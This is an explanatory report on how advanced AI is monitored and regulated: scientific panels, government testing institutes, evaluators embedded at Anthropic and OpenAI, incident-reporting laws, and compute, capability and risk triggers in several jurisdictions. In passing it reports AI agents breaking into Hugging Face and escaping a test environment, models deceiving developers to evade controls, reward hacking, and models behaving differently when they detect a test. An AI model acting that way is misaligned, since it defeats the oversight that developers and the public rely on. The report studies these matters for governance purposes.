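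A well-designed survey can show what a profession believes and how much its members disagree, and it can refute the claim that nobody knowledgeable is worried. It cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe, because respondents may share the same mistaken assumptions, as most forecasters of the biology trial did. Respondents who know how to build AI models also may not be experts on epidemics, power grids or how governments respond to emergencies.

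Individual warnings raise a similar difficulty. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading figures in the field backed him. Christiano had worked on AI safety for years and had co-written an influential 2016 paper on it with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

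He works at a leading developer and may see evidence that outsiders do not, which makes his warning harder both to dismiss and to check. The pioneers' support adds more weight if they examined the evidence separately than if they mainly trusted his judgment or had already reached the same view. "Meaningful" could describe a 1 percent risk or a much larger one, and that difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria published a long technical report with their warning, so skeptics such as Ellington could identify which step they doubted.

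## Who monitors advanced AI, and what are they able to see?

Christiano's warning was hard to check because outsiders cannot see most of the evidence held by the company he works for. Every organization that monitors advanced AI has the same problem, because companies often use their most capable models internally before giving anyone else access. Scientific panels, government institutes, outside evaluators and incident reports each give a partial view, and the companies control much of the information in it.

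### Two scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The UN, the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and 29 nations each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

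Governments do not approve the report line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. A delegation therefore cannot remove an inconvenient figure, but the findings are easier for a minister to ignore because no government has endorsed them.

The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through resolution 79/325. Governments adopted the resolution by consensus on August 26, 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. He also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the panel and the report is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had separate leaders.

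The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works much faster than the IPCC. It first met on March 3, 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, another report will come out in time for a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Between annual reports, the panel publishes thematic briefs on urgent subjects, such as one in September on the intrusion at Hugging Face.

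### Is the UN panel open enough?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown it was independent. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' financial and other interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence.

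The critics also questioned the panel's methods. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its report mostly presents a single view, with a note that "no member endorses every point". The critics could not tell why the report gave more attention to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, a choice that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They said they had found no evidence of improper influence and did not doubt the members' integrity. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

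The UN says members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company or institution" (UN, 2026). That describes their formal status but doesn't answer the request for individual declarations. Some relevant facts are public. The panel's *Panel Members* page, for example, lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, his AI safety organisation. In October, Tucker and colleagues again complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

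Publishing declarations of interest would take little effort and would remove an easy reason to dismiss the panel. The source of its evidence is a harder problem. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but, as the July critics pointed out, its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from the same developers. The panel can read that evidence more critically than a politician could, but it cannot replace data that companies have not released.

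### Government institutes

Two government institutes test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute looks for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar work. Both governments set up their institutes without the legal power to demand access to a model, so the institutes depend on agreements with developers.

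Developers have often cooperated with outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI has supported outside testing before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

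Under a voluntary arrangement, the company still chooses which version of a model to hand over, when, and for how long. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and can require access to a model if the documents are not enough. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. This resembles the asteroid network's warning, except that the law sets no numerical threshold for an alert and leaves the office to decide what to do next.

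Much less is known about the American system. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October). In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests are any good or what result would lead officials to object.

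There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Published test questions about viruses might help an attacker, and a company could train its models to pass a test it had seen. But those reasons do not apply to the procedure, or to the general level of danger at which officials would intervene. Companies and the public have a strong interest in knowing both, because the government can also shut down a model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues call this a reckless intervention, which officials imposed and reversed at their discretion, without any process set by statute.

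### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in the last weeks before its release. That began to change in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw "chains of thought", the working text they produce before answering.

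In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from the evaluator METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

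Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models among these categories. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

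The terms had their first real test on November 5, when METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason, since a faster race is one of the dangers under discussion, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would also remove such information. METR described the omissions in general terms, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

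Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded a month before the team started that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

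METR's record partly answers the charge about independence. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the company's evidence alone. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators who were merely friendly would be unlikely to publish such results. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has access only by invitation.

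### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access," but the agreements that followed are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

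| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
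| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

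According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included research models that OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model now, the board would learn of it but the public might not.

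Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal chat system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help evaluators notice what they have missed, and a rule like this probably discourages the people with the most awkward information from making contact.

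OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with them, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but thinks it has not kept Altman's promise.

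Apollo has since become more critical. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. It can at least say so publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. A report that is inconclusive because the company withheld access would not help readers judge the danger, though it would tell them something about the company.

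### What companies have to report

Incident reports can cover events that no evaluator was present to see. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

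- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

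The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries, so only the item on deception in these definitions could apply to it. Whether it does depends partly on whether the agents' behaviour amounted to deception, which the UN panel and its critics disagreed about. The company involved, which has an obvious interest in the answer, has to make that judgment first.

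The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so developers may not have to report an incident with a purely internal model.

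These reports have so far added little to public knowledge. California exempts them from its public records law, and its first summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until January 1, 2027. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish the reports it receives. People have learned of incidents mainly from companies' announcements, victims, researchers and journalists. Сизов wrote in October that since late August a new case of agents acting outside their instructions had become public every week or two. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more candidly, as it does in aviation, but it prevents outside researchers from using the reports to check whether incidents are becoming more common.

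### Why tests can miss dangerous behaviour

Even an evaluator with complete access to a finished model would miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose long before any final version existed. The danger also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone would not reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where a model runs and how staff respond to an alert.

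Evaluators can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks into a forbidden system once in every 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a break-in, while a company whose customers run a million tasks a day should expect ten daily. These estimates depend on the test tasks resembling the real ones, which they often don't.

Running more tests does not help if the model picks up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario, and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. A good result may mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when a situation looks like a test.

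A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The best remedy is probably to study records of ordinary use, which looks less like a test. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion by models that OpenAI uses internally, and METR will examine records from training. Only the developer has such records, so evaluators who use them depend more on its cooperation.

### Who has to respond?

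The four features used earlier to compare the asteroid network, WHO and the IPCC give the following picture for AI.

| Source of information | Access to data | Independence from developers | Triggers fixed in advance | Duty on someone to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two scientific panels | Mostly published research | Experts control the content, but rely on developers' evidence | None | None |
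| UK and US institutes | Unreleased models, by agreement | Public bodies that need companies' cooperation | None that the US has made public | None known |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Publishes freely, apart from redactions | Anthropic's own thresholds | Anthropic's own commitments |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models and records | Edit their own reports, subject to redactions and delays | None announced for the pilots | None announced for the pilots |
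| Incident reports | What the company discovers and reports | Low, because the company describes the event | Yes, in legal definitions | Companies must report, but authorities need not act |

Access has improved most. A year earlier, no outside team had worked inside a leading developer on terms comparable to METR's. Triggers have improved less, and most of the few that exist are the companies' own.

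The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below 2 and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

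Nobody outside the company could have raised this without access to the private report. But AI monitoring is still far from the asteroid network's 1 percent rule, which three centres could check independently. Anthropic chose its own threshold, estimated a quantity that its researchers and METR both find hard to measure, and decided for itself whether the estimate was high enough. METR could publish its disagreement but could not require the company to act on it.

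Bank examiners are in a stronger position than evaluators embedded in AI companies because they work for authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would prevent a company from removing evaluators whose findings it disliked. Governments would still have to decide which findings should require a company or regulator to act.

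## What have governments used as the trigger for AI rules?

Governments have tied rules on advanced AI to four kinds of trigger: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, an estimate of the risk it poses, and events such as a security breach. The quantities officials can measure most easily are the least closely related to danger.

### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in word-pieces, or tokens, and a program corrects the parameters as it goes. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The total, usually called training compute, is therefore roughly

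6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, beyond which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", but below the threshold of 10²⁶ that California uses to define a frontier model.

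The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, so the term covers much more than catastrophe. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

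The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend using it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The ozone negotiators had a better measure, because a tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever makes it. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in their capabilities and in how dangerous those capabilities are.

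A compute threshold can also miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using only 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the same formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet in January 2025 a reasoning model built on V3 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best available, on several mathematics and coding tests.

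A fixed compute threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, one with the same abilities would take only 10²⁵ a little over two years later and fall outside California's definition. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which the threshold doesn't count.

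Lawmakers have to allow for a threshold becoming too low, as growing budgets push harmless models over it, or too high, as better methods let dangerous models stay under it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would protect small developers from growing paperwork, but it would not help if smaller models became dangerous.

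### Capability

A capability trigger is a promise that if a model can do X, its developer will put safeguards Y in place. An undated article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the idea. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would release it only after making sure a determined person could not get such advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft by terrorists.

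People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same promise to apply safeguards if a dangerous capability appears, because the promise imposes little burden if none appears. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

Transformer describes three ways to enforce such promises. Companies could keep them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and follow their own, or governments could write them. The article favours the second option, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will break voluntary promises, but that nobody yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to fix the details in law. It also warns that a legislature that starts work only after a model crosses the threshold might need another 24 months.

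California and the EU have both taken roughly the middle course. California's largest developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds. They may change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories are expected to define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and to decide in advance what they will do at each one.

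Under the middle course, a company sets its own threshold and usually judges whether its models have crossed it, a weakness shown by Anthropic's disagreement with METR. Companies can also make their promises conditional. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a competitive market, but safeguards would then weaken when more than one company had a dangerous model.

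Capability thresholds also depend on tests that models may be able to detect, and a threshold such as "meaningfully help" leaves a lot to judgment. They still measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do, and Koessler and colleagues think capability thresholds should be the main trigger for extra safeguards.

### Estimated risk

In principle, a government could set a limit on acceptable risk, as other industries have. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

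For AI, an equivalent limit might cap how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. It would make companies and governments state openly how much danger they accept in return for the benefits. It would also make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its own results.

Almost no AI rule sets a numerical limit of this kind, mainly because nobody can check the risk estimate. Aviation engineers can estimate risk by combining the measured failure rates of thousands of parts, but AI has no comparable record. As with the pathogen laboratories, a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that the risk is low. A numerical limit would also give developers a reason to produce low estimates, which outsiders could seldom prove wrong.

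Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. Regulators or companies would agree on an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would probably push risk above it, and make those capabilities the trigger. The numbers would inform the decision without settling it. This seems sensible, but regulators or companies would still have to estimate how likely a given capability is to lead to harm, which is uncertain and hard to judge. In the biology trial described earlier, most of the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices.

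Several laws and bills refer to risk without setting a numerical threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had outside reviewers assess whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would have required a benefit-cost analysis, which is difficult because both the benefits and the risk are hard to estimate.

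### Events

An event trigger requires no forecast because it applies after something has happened. California and the EU both require developers to report certain incidents, but which ones depends on how the law defines an incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The July FRONTIER Act dropped that condition and would also have covered any theft of a model's weights. Under its definition, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

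The definition changed within weeks as the bill developed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also did not require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act restored them to the definition.

Events can also lead companies to act without a legal duty. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios) reports that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was much more cautious than its response to the first warning in May. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central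 system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to repair and when to resume.

The Hugging Face breach prompted official inquiries and was used to argue for legislation. When members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act that July, a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan quoted Representative Erin Houchin citing a system that had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week". Accidents in government laboratories had a similar effect on pathogen research in 2014.

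Event triggers work only if people notice smaller incidents before the catastrophe. AI has produced such warnings so far, but a misused model might cause mass death without an earlier failure that anyone recognised.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, developers would have had to assess the risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state board to oversee the field.

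Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to using a model's size and cost as the trigger. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill also did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

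Critics of the veto objected that this demand for evidence might be met only after a catastrophe. Transformer points out that people hope never to have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe, and suggests using capability triggers because they impose little until the evidence appears.

Newsom asked a group of experts led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li for advice. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess them, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. The group considered compute the best of the triggers based on cost, but advised combining it with other measures. It acknowledged that nobody knew whether the warnings about more extreme risks were right, but said the consequences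 of inaction would be extremely serious if they were.

The resulting law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, follows much of this advice. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

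- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Fifty casualties is far fewer than the deaths at stake in most of the earlier cases. A lower figure makes sense for a reporting law because smaller disasters are more likely, and they provide evidence about larger ones. The "single incident" condition may exclude harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds.

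SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised, but attached lighter duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a model. A crude trigger does less harm when it leads only to disclosure, because a company wrongly included has to write a report but keeps its product. From 2027, a state agency must advise each year on whether the definitions need updating.

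### New York

New York made the same change within a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text, including the ban, with duties close to California's. She said the two states were creating a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

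The Carnegie Endowment noticed this shift from liability towards transparency in state bills in July 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, though the federal government had opposed state laws on frontier AI. The consensus covers what companies should disclose, but not what level of danger should stop a release.

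### The European Union and China

The AI Act describes compute as one approximation of what a model can do, given the state of the art. The risks it addresses include help with weapons and loss of human control. Since August 2, 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce them. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The recall power is much stronger than any in California's law.

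The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way.

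China began with a different trigger, a service's ability to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require such services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so a dangerous internal model could fall outside them.

In 2026, Chinese officials and official publications paid more attention to catastrophic risk. On November 3, the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage of a system's life (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten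 human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (*Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong). Neither the announcement nor the essay specified what evidence would require a developer to stop.

### A voluntary order and a sudden recall

The US government chose voluntary cooperation on AI in June 2026, then took two models off the market ten days later. On June 2, President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.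 The agencies would use the results to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and would design a voluntary framework for such models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly does not create a licensing or permit requirement.

The government sets this capability trigger itself, so companies do not judge their own models. But it measures only cyber capabilities, and outsiders cannot see the threshold. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

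On June 12, the Commerce Department barred everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the directive covered even foreign employees of US companies and cyberdefenders in allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. According to Lawfare, the directive was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

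Anthropic said government officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the company disputed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and said other models on the market posed the same risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the government had published no standard for how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall, so nobody could check whether it was treating Anthropic like other developers.

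The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the rules a strained fit, because a model's future answers do not exist yet and the department has said that potential access is not a release. The government could have relied on a formal listing of model weights, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

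On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to his letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned the voluntary framework into "de facto licensing", since companies now know what the government can do if they don't cooperate. The episode might also discourage companies from reporting weaknesses, if a report can lead to a recall under an unannounced standard.

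### The September Accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes, oversees it. The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to a timetable, set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

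- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording closely matches the summer's breach. The trigger is a calendar date, so the companies must act regardless of what their models can do. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

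### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace these voluntary arrangements with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, which is a change for the FRONTIER Act. Its July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

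The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on disclosure and independent reviewers. Its July version used compute as a filter, then added duties according to a company's revenue and spending on AI. The strictest duties applied to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then have suspended the model's development or use. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The government would have had to justify the order at a hearing.

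These limits address many of the complaints about the June recall. Representative Lori Trahan's office also describes the procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with her, has not formally joined the new version.

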